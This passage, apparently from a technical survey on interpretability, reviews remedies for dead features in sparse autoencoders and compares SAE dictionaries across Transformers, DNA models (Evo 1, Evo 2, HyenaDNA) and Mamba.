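In Anthropic's February 2024 explanation, these features never found a useful decoder direction, so training pushed them to fire less. Some of the Transformer's neurons are weakly active on all text and have a nearly constant value after the SAE subtracts its bias, so putting encoder weight on them works like an extra negative bias. The failing features all use the same neurons this way, which makes their encoder rows similar. Anthropic concluded that the L1 penalty was killing features before they could find a direction.

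A count of dead features can make a remedy look better than it is. The usual test counts a feature as dead only if it has not fired for 10 million tokens, so a feature that fires once in 50,000 tokens counts as alive even if it represents nothing. Plotting how often each feature fires would reveal a group of these rare features. Gao and colleagues did not see a separate rare group in their TopK SAEs, which have no L1 penalty.

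### Ghost gradients

In January 2024 Anthropic described a replacement for resampling called ghost gradients. It leaves the dead features' weights in place and adds a term to the loss:

1. Run the SAE as usual and compute the residual $x - \hat{x}$.
2. Run it again using only the dead features (here, those silent for 2 million tokens), with an exponential function in place of the ReLU.
3. Scale the combined output of the dead features to half the length of the residual.
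4. Compute the squared error between that output and the residual, scale it to the size of the main reconstruction loss, and add it to the total.

The gradient calculation treats both scaling factors as constants. A ReLU gives no gradient when the pre-activation is negative, but the exponential does. At a pre-activation of $-3$, its value and slope are both about 0.05, so training can still move the feature. Because the output in step 3 has a smaller norm than the residual it has to match, the gradient mostly raises the dead features' pre-activations.

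SAEs trained with ghost gradients had very few dead features and often none. With the same number of live features, they did at least as well as SAEs trained with resampling. Ghost gradients roughly double the computation for a given dictionary size, but Anthropic argued that they could still take less computation overall, since more than half of the features in a very large SAE could die even with resampling. For example, if 60% of the features in a dictionary of 100,000 die, 40,000 remain. A dictionary of 50,000 trained with ghost gradients takes about the same computation and might keep nearly all its features alive.

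Ghost gradients fell out of use. In its February post, Anthropic reported that a bug had marked every feature as dead at the start of training, and that fixing the bug made the training loss worse. It also found little benefit from the method on models larger than one layer. In March, after fixing other bugs and changing other parts of its training, Anthropic wrote that several of its earlier interventions no longer gave meaningful improvements. The earlier posts on ghost gradients now refer readers to the March update.

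The April 2024 recipe on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread used neither resampling nor ghost gradients, because fewer than 1% of features were dead at the end of training. It raised the L1 penalty from zero over the first 5% of training, which probably gave features time to find a useful direction before the penalty could deactivate them. For L1 SAEs on Transformers, a better training setup can make reviving dead features unnecessary.

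Simon and colleagues later tested ghost gradients on ReLU SAEs. The method helped somewhat with features that a strong L1 penalty had killed, but it didn't fix those that a large activation mean had killed. They suspect that the exponential is too small when the mean pushes pre-activations far below zero. At $-20$, its slope is about $2 \times 10^{-9}$. The scaling in step 3 would cancel this if all dead features had equally negative pre-activations, but when these differ, nearly all of the gradient goes to the features closest to zero.

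### AuxK

AuxK, from Gao and colleagues, adapts ghost gradients to TopK. Let $e = x - \hat{x}$ be the error that the live features leave on a token. AuxK selects the $k_{aux}$ dead features with the largest pre-activations and uses them to reconstruct $e$:

$$\hat{e} = \sum_{i \in \text{top dead}} z_i\, d_i, \qquad L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \alpha\,\|e - \hat{e}\|^2$$

The usual settings are $k_{aux} = 512$ and $\alpha = 1/32$. Gao and colleagues choose $k_{aux}$ as a power of two near half the activation's dimension, which would suggest 1,024 for Qwen3.5-2B, whose activations have 2,048 dimensions. Training was not very sensitive to either setting. AuxK adds only about 10% to the computation, because the encoder has already computed every pre-activation for the main loss. At large scale the AuxK loss was very occasionally NaN, and Gao and colleagues set it to zero when that happened.

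In the invented example with six features and $k = 2$, features 1 and 4 fired and left the error $e = (0.2, 0.1, -0.2)$. Feature 5 had a pre-activation of 0.9 and got no gradient. Suppose feature 5 is dead, its decoder direction is $(0.6, 0, -0.8)$, and $k_{aux} = 1$. The value that best fits the error is $d_5 \cdot e = 0.28$. AuxK therefore lowers the feature's value from 0.9 towards 0.28 and turns its direction towards $e$.

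A lower value makes feature 5 less likely to reach the top two on this token, where it would have to exceed 1.5. AuxK therefore revives a feature indirectly, by gradually aligning the feature's direction with errors that the live features make repeatedly. On tokens where such an error is large, the feature's value can become large enough for TopK to select it.

The death rate of up to 90% without remedies comes from Gao and colleagues' comparison on GPT-2 small, with about 2 million features and $k = 32$. With AuxK, the number of dead features there rose early in training and then fell to almost none. Their largest SAE, which had 7% dead features, was not trained to convergence. They also noticed that lowering the learning rate late in training reduced the number of dead features, though they call this anecdotal.

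### Starting the encoder as the transpose of the decoder

Gao and colleagues credit the reduction in dead features mostly to the combination of AuxK and initializing $W_{enc}$ parallel to the transpose of $W_{dec}$. With this initialization, which adds no training compute, each feature's encoder and decoder start out pointing in the same random direction.

They don't explain why this helps, but a short calculation suggests a reason. Suppose a feature with a unit decoder direction $d$ fires with value $z$. If we ignore the other features, this changes the squared error by $z^2 - 2z(d \cdot x)$. If the encoder row is also $d$ and the biases are zero, then $z = d \cdot x$ and the error falls by $z^2$. If the encoder row is unrelated to $d$, then $d \cdot x$ averages about zero and the error rises by $z^2$ on average. Training then lowers the feature's value on the tokens where it fires, so it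 soon drops out of the top $k$. Resampling also makes the encoder row and decoder direction match, since it copies one input into both.

The encoder and decoder matrices can differ after the first training step. Bricken and colleagues found that features with similar decoder directions have encoder rows that tilt away from each other, which reduces false activations. In Nanda's replication, the median cosine between a feature's encoder row and decoder direction was 0.5.

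On GPT-2 small, the transposed initialization also substantially lowered the reconstruction error. These SAEs started with the bias $b$ at a central point of the activations too, so these results don't show how well AuxK or the transposed initialization would work with a large uncorrected mean.

### What happens to dead features during training

Simon and colleagues tracked individual features through training on synthetic data, where they could set $\gamma$ directly. Each activation had 50 dimensions and was the sum of 5 of 100 known features, plus a constant offset in one coordinate. The SAEs had 100 features with $k = 5$ and trained for up to 2 million steps.

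At the start, the features best aligned with the mean fire on every token and learn to reproduce the mean. Their decoder directions have length 1, so their values must be large, which raises the pre-activation that other features need to reach the top $k$. Once these features have captured the mean, their values shrink and the threshold falls, so other features can enter the top $k$ and begin to learn. At $\gamma = 20$ this took about 200,000 steps, and the timing was nearly the same when the researchers froze the SAE's bias.

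Lowering the selection threshold can't revive a feature whose pre-activation is always negative, because the pre-activation stays below zero. Such a feature revives only when the bias $b$ moves towards the mean and removes the negative shift. These features never revived with a frozen bias, but with a trainable bias at $\gamma = 20$, their number was still falling after 2 million steps.

The recovery also kills features. The same training pressure that shrinks the values of the live features pushes some of them below zero on every token, and they die by ReLU. Simon and colleagues call this collateral death. It becomes more common as $\gamma$ rises:

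| $\gamma$ | New ReLU deaths per 100 TopK revivals, without AuxK | With AuxK |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | none | near 0 |
| 14 | 29 | near 0 |
| 20 | 50 | near 0 |
| 30 | about 100 | about 100 |

At $\gamma = 30$ the total number of dead features hardly changes, although many features are reviving and dying. The same happened on real activations. In one layer of the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, the share of features dead by TopK fell by 79 percentage points while the share dead by ReLU rose by 76.

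### Why the bias learns slowly

In these experiments, the bias reached about 99% of the mean within 200,000 steps when $\gamma$ was 5 or less. After 2 million steps, it had reached only about 90% at $\gamma = 20$ and between 50% and 70% when $\gamma$ was 30 or more. Without AuxK, 75% to 90% of features were still dead at that point when $\gamma$ was 30 or more.

One cause is that the encoder multiplies its weights by the input but only adds the bias. If a coordinate of the activation is always near 1,000, changing an encoder weight by 0.001 changes the pre-activation by 1, so the features can adapt to a large mean through tiny weight changes. The bias has to change by the full size of the mean. Adam changes each parameter by roughly the learning rate per step, and the highest rate that Simon and colleagues tried on real activations was 0.001, so a coordinate of the bias can move by about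 100 in 100,000 steps. The mean of AlphaFold3's activations has a length of about 80,000, and after 100,000 steps the bias had captured less than 0.3% of it.

The features also slow the bias's training, because once they have learned to reproduce the mean, the remaining error is small and no longer pushes the bias consistently in one direction. When Simon and colleagues froze every feature and trained only the bias, it reached 99% of the mean in 120,000 steps at $\gamma = 20$. In normal training it had reached 87% after a million steps.

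Recovery time therefore depends on the length of the mean, while the share of features dead at the start depends on $\gamma$. A layer of ESM3 and a layer of AlphaFold3 both had a $\gamma$ of about 15 and started with about 98% dead features, but ESM3's mean was 160 times shorter. After the same amount of training, ESM3 had 83% dead features and AlphaFold3 still had 98%.

Scaling the activations down should speed up recovery for the same reason, but it doesn't remove the mean. On layer 24 of ESM3, normalizing each activation vector reduced dead features from about 75% to 20%, but the SAE captured fewer biological concepts than one trained on the raw activations.

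### Where AuxK helps

In Simon and colleagues' experiments, features that lost the TopK competition revived at about the same speed with or without AuxK, although they write in the introduction that AuxK speeds up this revival. The bias didn't learn the mean any faster with AuxK either. AuxK gives no gradient to features with negative pre-activations, because it applies a ReLU before reconstructing the error.

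AuxK prevents collateral death. A feature that is positive but outside the top $k$ gets a gradient from AuxK, which helps keep it above zero while the live features shrink. For $\gamma$ between 10 and 20, many of the persistent deaths are collateral, so AuxK can determine whether the dictionary recovers fully or stays largely dead. For $\gamma$ of 30 or more, most of the features dead by ReLU were already dead at initialization. The pre-activations also change too steeply for AuxK to offset, as the last row of the table shows.

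The results for AuxK at $\gamma = 40$ are inconsistent. In one experiment, AuxK brought the number of dead features close to zero after about 800,000 steps. In another, more than 84% of features were dead with AuxK at every learning rate except the highest. The second experiment used 8,192 features instead of the usual 100 for synthetic data, which may explain the difference.

### Mean-centering

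Setting the bias to the activation mean $\mu$ before training removes the shift from the start. The pre-activation of feature $i$ becomes

$$z_i = w_i \cdot (x - \mu) + b_{enc,i}$$

where $b_{enc,i}$ is the feature's encoder bias, if the SAE has one. This is equivalent to subtracting the mean from every activation and adding it back after decoding, and it takes no extra computation during training.

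Researchers used centering before they had the explanation for it. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues initialized the bias to a central point of the data, after finding that SAEs without a bias failed on toy problems. Gao and colleagues used the same initialization. According to Simon and colleagues, later Anthropic recipes left this step out, although the 2025 recipe sets the encoder biases so that each feature fires at a chosen rate, which partly corrects for the mean.

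All three groups that centered their SAEs used the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the activation vectors. A few very long vectors can drag the ordinary average far away from a typical activation but hardly move the geometric median. The choice made little difference on 15 of the 19 models in the survey. On the other four it mattered a great deal, as these shares of features dead at initialization show:

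| Starting bias | DINOv3-B, layer 3 | DINOv3-7B, layer 4 | ModernBERT, layer 16 | ModernBERT-Large, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero (no centering) | 57.6% | 87.6% | 55.1% | 34.5% |
| Average | 91.7% | 59.0% | 89.0% | 88.3% |
| Geometric median | 0.0% | 2.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On three of these models, centering on the average was worse than not centering. Simon and colleagues estimated the median from only 500 tokens.

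In layer 24 of ESM3, where $\gamma$ is about 8, roughly 75% of features were dead at the end of training without a remedy. AuxK reduced this to about 25%, where it levelled off. With centering, the share started near zero and stayed there. At initialization, centering reduced the share of dead features in AlphaFold3 from 98% to under 5%. GPT-2 and the Pythia models, which have a low $\gamma$, changed very little.

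Centered SAEs also found more of the structure that researchers expected. Simon and colleagues counted how many of 187 known protein concepts at least one feature could detect with an F1 score above 0.7, using $k = 16$:

| Dictionary size | Without centering | With centering |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

A centered dictionary of 2,048 features found 100 of the 187 protein concepts tested, while an uncentered one four times as large found 73. The researchers chose these concepts from a list of 833 because SAE features had already detected them at least moderately well in a related protein model, so the counts don't generalize to all protein concepts. The comparison is still fair because every SAE in the table was tested on the same concepts. On synthetic data, where the true directions are known, the average cosine similarity between each true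 direction and its closest learned feature was 0.97 with centering and 0.38 without.

These are large gains, but they come from activations with a large mean. Centering should do little for a language model whose $\gamma$ is below 1. It adds almost no compute, so centering with the geometric median is still the sensible default.

### Deaths that centering doesn't prevent

Centering can't help when activations vary along only a few directions. Whitening, which equalizes the variance across directions, addresses that case.

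Training can also kill features, for instance when the learning rate is too high. Simon and colleagues' paper leaves it unclear how much this matters after centering. They write that the learning rate alone could raise the share of dead features above 90% on synthetic data, whether or not the activations were centered. But in the figure they refer to, the centered SAEs stay below 6% at every learning rate across a hundredfold range.

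Stronger pressure towards sparsity has a clearer effect, as in the centered ReLU SAE that lost about 80% of its features under a large L1 penalty. Simon and colleagues add that lowering $k$ during training can do the same to a TopK SAE. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso advise starting with a high limit on active features and lowering it, which recovered the true features on synthetic data, but anyone following that schedule should watch the number of dead features as $k$ falls. A small fixed $k$ also leaves more features dead, as in Young's sweep over $k$ on the centered recurrent state of Qwen3.5-0.8B.

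JumpReLU SAEs can avoid dead features by being less sparse. With centering, they had no dead features on AlphaFold3 or Evo 1, but more than 640 features were active per token, against a target of 64.

The optimizer is another possible cause. While a feature is silent, Adam's running averages of its gradients decay towards zero. If the feature then fires, the average that sets the step size is still tiny, so the step is too large. With Adam's usual settings (0.9 and 0.999), the weights of a feature that fires regularly move by at most about one learning rate per step. A single firing after a very long silence moves each weight by about 30 times the learning rate over the next few dozen steps, which can silence the feature again. SparseAdam, a version of the optimizer, updates the averages only when a feature receives a gradient. Simon and colleagues didn't test it, but they cite a 2025 paper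 by Wang, Ge and others on attention outputs in which it substantially reduced this kind of death.

### Remedies on recurrent and hybrid models

The Qwen team trained its Qwen3.5 dictionaries with an auxiliary loss but did not report results without it, so it is unknown how much the loss contributed to their low number of dead features.

Young combined centering, an auxiliary loss and resampling on recurrent states, more remedies than anyone else working on recurrent models. Young claims that dropping either the auxiliary loss or resampling roughly doubled the share of dead features, which is the closest thing to a comparison of remedies on such a model. This can't be true of the main dictionaries, where most features were dead even with all three remedies, so the share could not have doubled. Naihin and Stambler found that centering and an auxiliary loss can also fail on an ordinary Transformer,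 at layer 27 of Qwen3-8B.

No published study appears to compare resampling, AuxK and centering on the residual stream of a Mamba, RWKV or Qwen3.5 model. The argument for centering should apply to these models too, but centering may not be enough. Evo 1, the only hybrid that Simon and colleagues tested, was also the only model where centering left most features dead at the layer they chose for training.

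For a hybrid such as Qwen3.5, the geometric median is probably a safer initial value for the bias than the mean, because hybrids can have extremely large activations on the first token of a text. If that token's vector were 100 times as long as the others, it would shift the mean over 64-token passages by more than 1.5 times the length of a typical vector.

Training four SAEs on the same layer of Qwen3.5-2B, one for each combination of centering and AuxK being on or off, would show how much each method contributes. All four should initialize the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, and the comparison should include how often each feature fires as well as the number of dead features.

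## Dictionaries for the DNA models HyenaDNA, Evo 1 and Evo 2

The standard recipe for training SAEs fails most clearly on Evo 1. Like HyenaDNA and Evo 2, Evo 1 reads DNA one nucleotide (A, C, G or T) at a time and processes it mainly with Hyena layers, which are long convolutions. Simon and colleagues trained SAEs on a middle layer of many models, and centering nearly eliminated the features that were dead at initialization on all of them except Evo 1. Other groups have published dictionaries for Evo 2 and HyenaDNA and shown what some of the features match, but they report much less about how well the training went.

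### Evo 1 after centering

Evo 1 has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion nucleotides from the genomes of prokaryotes (bacteria and archaea), according to the review *Language Modelling Techniques for Analysing the Impact of Human Genetic Variation*.

Simon and colleagues used TopK SAEs with 8,192 features and $k = 64$ on layer 14, where activations have 4,096 dimensions. Without centering, 96% of the features were dead at initialization. About 17% were never positive, and another 79% were sometimes positive but never among the 64 largest. With centering, every feature was sometimes positive, but 73% still never reached the top 64. After training, about 58% were still dead.

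The remaining deaths come from the shape of the activations. Principal components are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the data vary along them. In Evo 1's layer 14, just 4 of the 4,096 components hold 99% of the variance. If $u_j$ is the $j$-th component and $\lambda_j$ the variance along it, the pre-activation of a feature with encoder row $w$ has the variance

$$w^\top \Sigma\, w = \sum_j \lambda_j\,(w \cdot u_j)^2$$

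where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. When four of the $\lambda_j$ are far larger than the rest, a feature's pre-activation depends almost entirely on its four dot products with those components. The other 4,092 hardly affect which features win.

We can roughly estimate how many features this can kill by assuming that the activations vary equally along $r$ directions and not at all along the others, and that the tokens cover every direction within that space. A feature's dot products with the $r$ directions then behave like $r$ independent normal variables. To be among the top 64 of 8,192 on some token, the feature needs a value 2.42 standard deviations above the average, the same threshold as in the derivation for a large mean. It can reach that value only if the vector of its $r$ dot products is longer than 2.42. Under these assumptions, 98% of features would be dead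 with one direction, 95% with two and 79% with four. Evo 1's 73% is close to the last figure, though partly by luck, since its four components are unlikely to be equally strong. With four directions, widening the dictionary to 32,768 features would raise the dead share from 79% to 92%.

The median pre-activation variance of live features in Evo 1 was 2.9 times that of dead ones, but no sharp cutoff separated the two groups. Many features follow the same few signals, so a weaker feature tends to peak on the same tokens as a stronger one and never makes the top k. Some low-variance features stay live because they peak on tokens where the dominant features have ordinary values.

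### Effective rank

Effective rank measures how many directions the variance is spread over. With $p_i = \lambda_i / \sum_j \lambda_j$ for the share of the variance along component $i$, Simon and colleagues compute

$$\mathrm{erank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

after normalizing each token's vector. If four components share the variance equally, the effective rank is exactly 4. If one of two components holds 90% and the other 10%, it is about 1.4. In Evo 1's layer 14 it is about 3, or 0.07% of the 4,096 dimensions.

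Their rule is that centering isn't enough when the effective rank is below about 2% of the activation's dimension. The evidence is a table of 19 models, each represented by the layer with the most dead features after centering. These are the layers below or near the limit:

| Model and layer | Kind | Effective rank, % of $d$ | Dead, no centering | Dead, centered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 1, layer 14 | DNA | 0.07 | 95.9% | 73.0% |
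| DINOv3-7B, layer 1 | vision | 0.12 | 74.6% | 23.5% |
| ESM2-3B, layer 1 | protein | 1.22 | 98.1% | 25.7% |
| DINOv2-L, layer 1 | vision | 1.30 | 55.8% | 2.3% |
| ESM3, layer 1 | protein | 1.44 | 98.9% | 20.8% |
| ProGen2-base, layer 1 | protein | 1.44 | 59.5% | 22.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, layer 4 | images | 1.80 | 61.4% | 0.0% |
| ProGen2-large, layer 1 | protein | 1.85 | 51.0% | 0.5% |
| DINOv3-B, layer 1 | vision | 2.85 | 86.4% | 1.0% |

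All 11 models above the 2% limit had at most 1% dead features after centering, so a high effective rank is good evidence that centering alone is enough. A low effective rank means only that it may not be enough, since three of the eight models below the limit were fine with centering alone. No single limit would separate those three from the other five, because DINOv2-L, one of the three, has a lower effective rank than ESM3, one of the five. The effective rank also doesn't predict how many features die. DINOv3-7B has nearly as low an effective rank as Evo 1 but a third as many dead features. The table covers only one dictionary width and one value of $k$, and a wider dictionary would probably raise the limit.

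Such low ranks also make variance explained nearly useless as a measure of SAE quality. An SAE with only a few directions would explain 99% of the variance in Evo 1 by reproducing just the top four components. Loss recovered on next-nucleotide prediction is a better check for a layer like this one.

### PCA whitening

PCA whitening changes the data so that the activations vary equally in every direction:

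1. Subtract the average activation $\mu$ and compute the covariance matrix $\Sigma$.
2. Find the principal components $u_j$ and their variances $\lambda_j$.
3. Replace each activation by the coordinates $y_j = u_j \cdot (x - \mu) / \sqrt{\lambda_j}$, which all have variance 1.
4. Train the SAE on $y$. To use a feature with decoder direction $d$ in the model, convert it back to $\sum_j \sqrt{\lambda_j}\, d_j\, u_j$.

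Whitening left no dead features at initialization on any of the 19 models, including Evo 1. Simon and colleagues also tried partial whitening, which changes each component's variance from $\lambda_j$ to $\lambda_j^{1-\alpha}$, so $\alpha = 0$ leaves the data unchanged and $\alpha = 1$ whitens them fully. On Evo 1, the share of dead features fell steadily as $\alpha$ rose and reached zero at about $\alpha = 0.6$. At that setting, a component that started with 1,000 times the variance of another still has about 16 times as much. This is strong evidence that uneven variance causes dead features, since nothing else about the data changes.

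Z-scoring, which scales each coordinate to variance 1 without rotating, only lowered Evo 1's share from 73% to 49%. It fails when coordinates are correlated. For example, two coordinates that are always equal can both have variance 1, but the data still vary along a single diagonal line.

The drawback of whitening is that it changes what the SAE learns. The squared error on $y$ weights every component equally, so the top four components in Evo 1 drop from 99% of the variance to 0.1% (4 of 4,096). Nearly all of the loss then comes from directions that held 1% of the original variance. Those directions could contain most of Evo 1's information about genes, or mostly noise. We can't tell which from the whitening results, because they are all counts at initialization. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* found that whitening improved feature quality on SAEBench, but that benchmark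 uses language models. Partial whitening at $\alpha = 0.6$ would be a sensible first attempt on Evo 1 because it eliminates dead features with less distortion than full whitening.

### Active Subspace Initialization

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, proposed a method that leaves the data alone and changes only the SAE's starting weights. It has a setting $d_{init}$, the number of directions to keep:

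1. Collect activations, subtract their average, and find the $d_{init}$ directions along which they vary most. Let these be the columns of a matrix $V$.
2. Draw random decoder directions as usual.
3. Replace each decoder direction $d_i$ by its projection $V V^\top d_i$, which removes everything outside the chosen directions.
4. Copy the result into the encoder, so that each feature's encoder row equals its decoder direction.

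Suppose the activations have three coordinates and vary only in the first two. A feature's random initial direction $(0.6, 0, 0.8)$ then becomes $(0.6, 0, 0)$, which removes its largest component, the one along the coordinate that does not vary.

The main experiments use the attention outputs of the Transformer Llama-3.1-8B, with 4,096 dimensions, 32,768 features, $k = 50$ and $d_{init} = 768$. Each SAE saw 800 million tokens. The figures below are dead features, with the normalized error after the comma:

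| Layer | TopK alone | With AuxK | With Active Subspace Initialization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 25,836, 0.329 | 98, 0.298 | 5,308, 0.289 |
| 15 | 16,144, 0.334 | 55, 0.322 | 4, 0.317 |
| 23 | 15,542, 0.213 | 332, 0.202 | 27, 0.201 |

The error was lower than with AuxK at all three layers, even at layer 7, where over 5,000 features stayed dead. This suggests that some features AuxK revives contribute little. With a million features at layer 15, the initialization alone left more dead features than AuxK. Combined with the SparseAdam optimizer, it reduced the share of dead features from 87% to below 1%. Wang and colleagues say the gains are marginal where activations aren't low-rank, and that they have shown a correlation between low rank and dead features but not the cause. Simon and colleagues' partial whitening helps fill that gap.

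On Evo 1 the method doesn't work. The first few of the top 768 components still have nearly all the variance, so TopK keeps selecting the same features. Simon and colleagues got few dead features only with $d_{init}$ at 1 or 2. At 1, every feature is essentially the first principal component or its opposite, so the dictionary has thousands of live features but almost no content. The results in their appendix show that the method doesn't fix the most extreme cases, although they appear under a heading stating that it "fixes the remaining cases".

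The two papers also measure effective rank differently, which matters to anyone applying the 2% rule. Wang and colleagues use the shares of the singular values, which are proportional to standard deviations, while Simon and colleagues use variances, which give large values more weight because they are squared. For one direction with a standard deviation of 100 and 1,000 directions with a standard deviation of 1, the first method gives an effective rank of about 720 and the second about 2.5. Wang and colleagues' figure of roughly 2,500 for Llama's attention outputs therefore can't be compared directly with the figure of 3 for Evo 1, although the gap would presumably remain large if both were measured the same way.

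### Architecture, data or layer

Low rank can occur without long convolutions. The other models in the table that centering didn't fix, DINOv3-7B, ESM2-3B, ESM3 and ProGen2-base, are all Transformers. Their middle layers didn't have the problem, but Evo 1 has it at layer 14, in the middle of the model.

Layer 14 may not be representative of Evo 1, however. Simon and colleagues chose it for training because it lies in the middle of the model, but it turned out to be the worst of the 31 layers they measured at initialization. The table lists each model's worst layer. Another layer of Evo 1 might give a much better dictionary with centering alone.

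The data can also affect effective rank. Wang and colleagues measured an effective rank of 3,140 on Chinese text and 2,000 on computer code in the residual stream at the middle layer of Qwen3-8B. A model that reads four letters might have even less varied activations. But the difference between text and code is small compared with the drop to 3 in Evo 1, and the HyenaDNA and Evo 2 papers and posts discussed below don't report an effective rank.

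Evo 1 was the only DNA model in the survey and the only one with Hyena layers, so the results don't show whether the DNA or the Hyena layers are responsible. Running the same DNA through a Transformer DNA model would help, as would comparing Evo 1's Hyena layers with its attention layers. Neither test requires training an SAE. The Evo 1 result is a reason to measure effective rank before training an SAE on hybrid language models such as Qwen3.5, but it is only weak evidence that they will have the same problem.

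### The Evo 2 dictionary

Evo 2, the successor to Evo 1 from the nonprofit Arc Institute, has versions with 7 and 40 billion parameters and was trained on DNA from all domains of life. The interpretability company Goodfire and Arc Institute trained SAEs on the 7-billion-parameter version, which has 32 layers. Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* (2025) describes this work. The Evo 2 paper uses the layer 26 SAE, released publicly as *Evo 2 Layer 26 Mixed*.

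The dictionary uses BatchTopK, which shares the budget of active features across a batch. Goodfire first trained ReLU SAEs because it was concerned about features that fire very often, but it saw none and switched to BatchTopK. The training loss was better than with ReLU, and the features looked "equally crisp" by eye. The training data were an even mix of high-quality reference genomes from prokaryotes and eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals and plants).

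*Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (Guntoro, Dack and colleagues, 2026) gives the width as 32,768 features for activations of 4,096 numbers, an expansion factor of 8. Goodfire's post doesn't give $k$, the preprocessing or the number of dead features. Its encoder formula, $W_e x + b_e$, doesn't subtract a bias from the input, so whether training began with centered activations depends on the starting values of the encoder bias, which the post also omits. It is therefore unclear from the release whether Evo 2 shares Evo 1's problem. Anyone with the weights could find out by running the SAE over 10 million nucleotides and counting the features that never fire.

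Goodfire trained SAEs on both Hyena and attention layers and chose layer 26, a Hyena layer, because its features looked the most biologically interesting on first inspection. This shows that an SAE can find meaningful features after a long-convolution layer, but not that such layers are better than attention layers. Goodfire considers layer 26 late compared with the layers it uses for language-model SAEs. The suggested reason is that a model needs fewer final layers to choose among four letters than among a large vocabulary.

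Features in the dictionary matched coding sequences (the parts of DNA that specify proteins), the genes for two kinds of RNA used in making proteins, and prophages, which are viral genomes embedded in bacterial DNA. Others matched the boundaries between coding and non-coding parts of genes. Some fired where the encoded protein would fold into a helix or a sheet, although the model was trained only on DNA. Goodfire says it checked many features by computing F1 scores against known annotations, but the post shows examples rather than scores. Steering the model with these features had shown only early promise.

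Outside groups have since tested two of these uses. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding prophages, applied the prophage feature, number 19,746, to its whole test set. The feature fired cleanly on prophages in some genomes, but in others it was noisy or fired elsewhere. With a clustering step added, it reached an average Matthews correlation of 0.636 (1 is perfect and 0 is chance), against 0.680 for a classifier trained on Evo 2. That is a good result for a single feature trained without labels, but the variation between genomes shows that a few well-chosen ones can make a feature look more reliable than it is.

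Guntoro and colleagues looked for antibiotic-resistance genes. A linear classifier on the layer 26 activations ranked a region with such a gene above a matched region without one 89% of the time, and a classifier that learned which nucleotides to focus on did so 98% of the time. The SAE had features associated with resistance, but they were less consistent than the classifiers. These features were also chosen on the same data used to display them. Some of the 32,768 features will separate two groups by chance, so Guntoro and colleagues rightly describe the matches as candidates.

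Another group trained its own dictionaries on layer 26 to help filter out false reports of large changes in human DNA. *A systematic assessment of machine learning for structural variant filtering* compared 31 TopK configurations, with 2,048 to 32,768 features and $k$ from 4 to 128. The narrowest dictionaries had half as many features as the activation has dimensions. The loss also included two other terms and an L1 penalty, which would bring back the shrinkage that TopK avoids.

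### The HyenaDNA dictionary

HyenaDNA is a much smaller model and has no attention layers. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models*, Guan, He and Zhang (2025) trained an SAE on the third layer of HyenaDNA-small-32k, a version trained on the human reference genome. They shuffled the activations across all the training sequences, which were 32,000 nucleotides long. The dictionary has 8,192 features, an expansion factor of 32 over the 256-dimensional activations.

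The SAE used an L1 penalty of 0.1 instead of TopK, and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. At such a low rate, the bias could hardly have moved far enough to match a large activation mean, and the paper doesn't mention centering the activations. It also doesn't report L0, reconstruction error or the number of dead features.

The evaluation asked whether features match the binding sites of transcription factors, proteins that attach to DNA and switch genes on or off. It went as follows:

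1. Take the binding sites on chromosome 14 from JASPAR, a database of the short DNA patterns (motifs) that transcription factors prefer.
2. Keep the sites that pass filters on motif frequency and p-value.
3. Label each nucleotide according to whether it lies in a site for a given motif.
4. Count a feature as active on a nucleotide when its value is above 0.15.
5. Compute the feature's precision (the share of its active nucleotides that lie in a site), its recall (the share of site nucleotides on which it is active) and its F1 score.

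Several features had relatively high precision for specific motifs, including two from the zinc-finger class of transcription factors and one from the MADS-box class, which has a role in muscle development. Recall varied, so a feature that fires mostly at its motif may still miss many of the motif's sites.

JASPAR's genome-wide binding sites are predicted from sequence, not measured, so a feature can score well by recognizing a short string of letters even if the model has learned nothing about gene regulation. Guan and colleagues also found features for single nucleotides, such as one that fired on cytosine (C) along a stretch of 500 nucleotides. Finding these features in the third layer confirms that the SAE works at a basic level, but it is little evidence of what the model has learned, because the model receives each nucleotide as input.

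## Comparing dictionaries trained on Mamba and on Transformers

Guan and colleagues could check their HyenaDNA features against a database of binding sites. No such list exists for the concepts in a language model, but a second model can serve as a reference. A feature that appears in both a Mamba model and a Transformer is less likely to be an accident of one network. If it appears in only one, the cause may be the architecture, but it may also be the SAE's width, sparsity rule or random starting weights.

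### Matching features by when they fire

*Towards Universality* (Wang et al., ICLR 2025) is an early systematic comparison, using Mamba-130M and the Transformer Pythia-160M. Both models were trained on the Pile and use the same tokens, so their activations line up token by token. Wang and colleagues trained one L1-penalized SAE after each layer, 12 for Pythia and 24 for Mamba, all with the same width and an expansion factor of 32.

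Comparing the decoder directions of the two models would be meaningless, because the coordinates of their residual streams are unrelated. Wang and colleagues therefore compared when features fire. They ran both models over the same million tokens and recorded every feature's value on every token. Let $v_i$ be the values of Pythia's feature $i$, with mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$, and $v_j$ those of Mamba's feature $j$. The score of feature $i$ is

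$$\rho_i = \max_j \frac{E[(v_i - \mu_i)(v_j - \mu_j)]}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j}$$

This is the correlation with its best partner among all features in all 24 Mamba SAEs, or about 590,000 candidates.

The score depends on how strongly features fire as well as where. If two features fire on the same two tokens out of ten, one with values 4 and 1 and the other with values 1 and 4, their correlation is only 0.38.

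A maximum over so many candidates is positive even for unrelated features, so the score needs baselines. A random SAE with the same width and sparsity would give an average above 0.196 less than 1% of the time. Individual neurons averaged 0.291. Wang and colleagues also measured how high the score can reasonably get, by matching Pythia with a second Pythia model trained from a different random seed, and by matching two sets of SAEs trained on the same Pythia model. These are the averages:

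| Setting | Pythia to Mamba | Pythia to a second Pythia | Same Pythia, new SAE seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 0.681 | 0.725 | 0.806 |
| Half the L1 penalty | 0.673 | 0.717 | 0.800 |
| Twice the L1 penalty | 0.720 | 0.766 | 0.833 |
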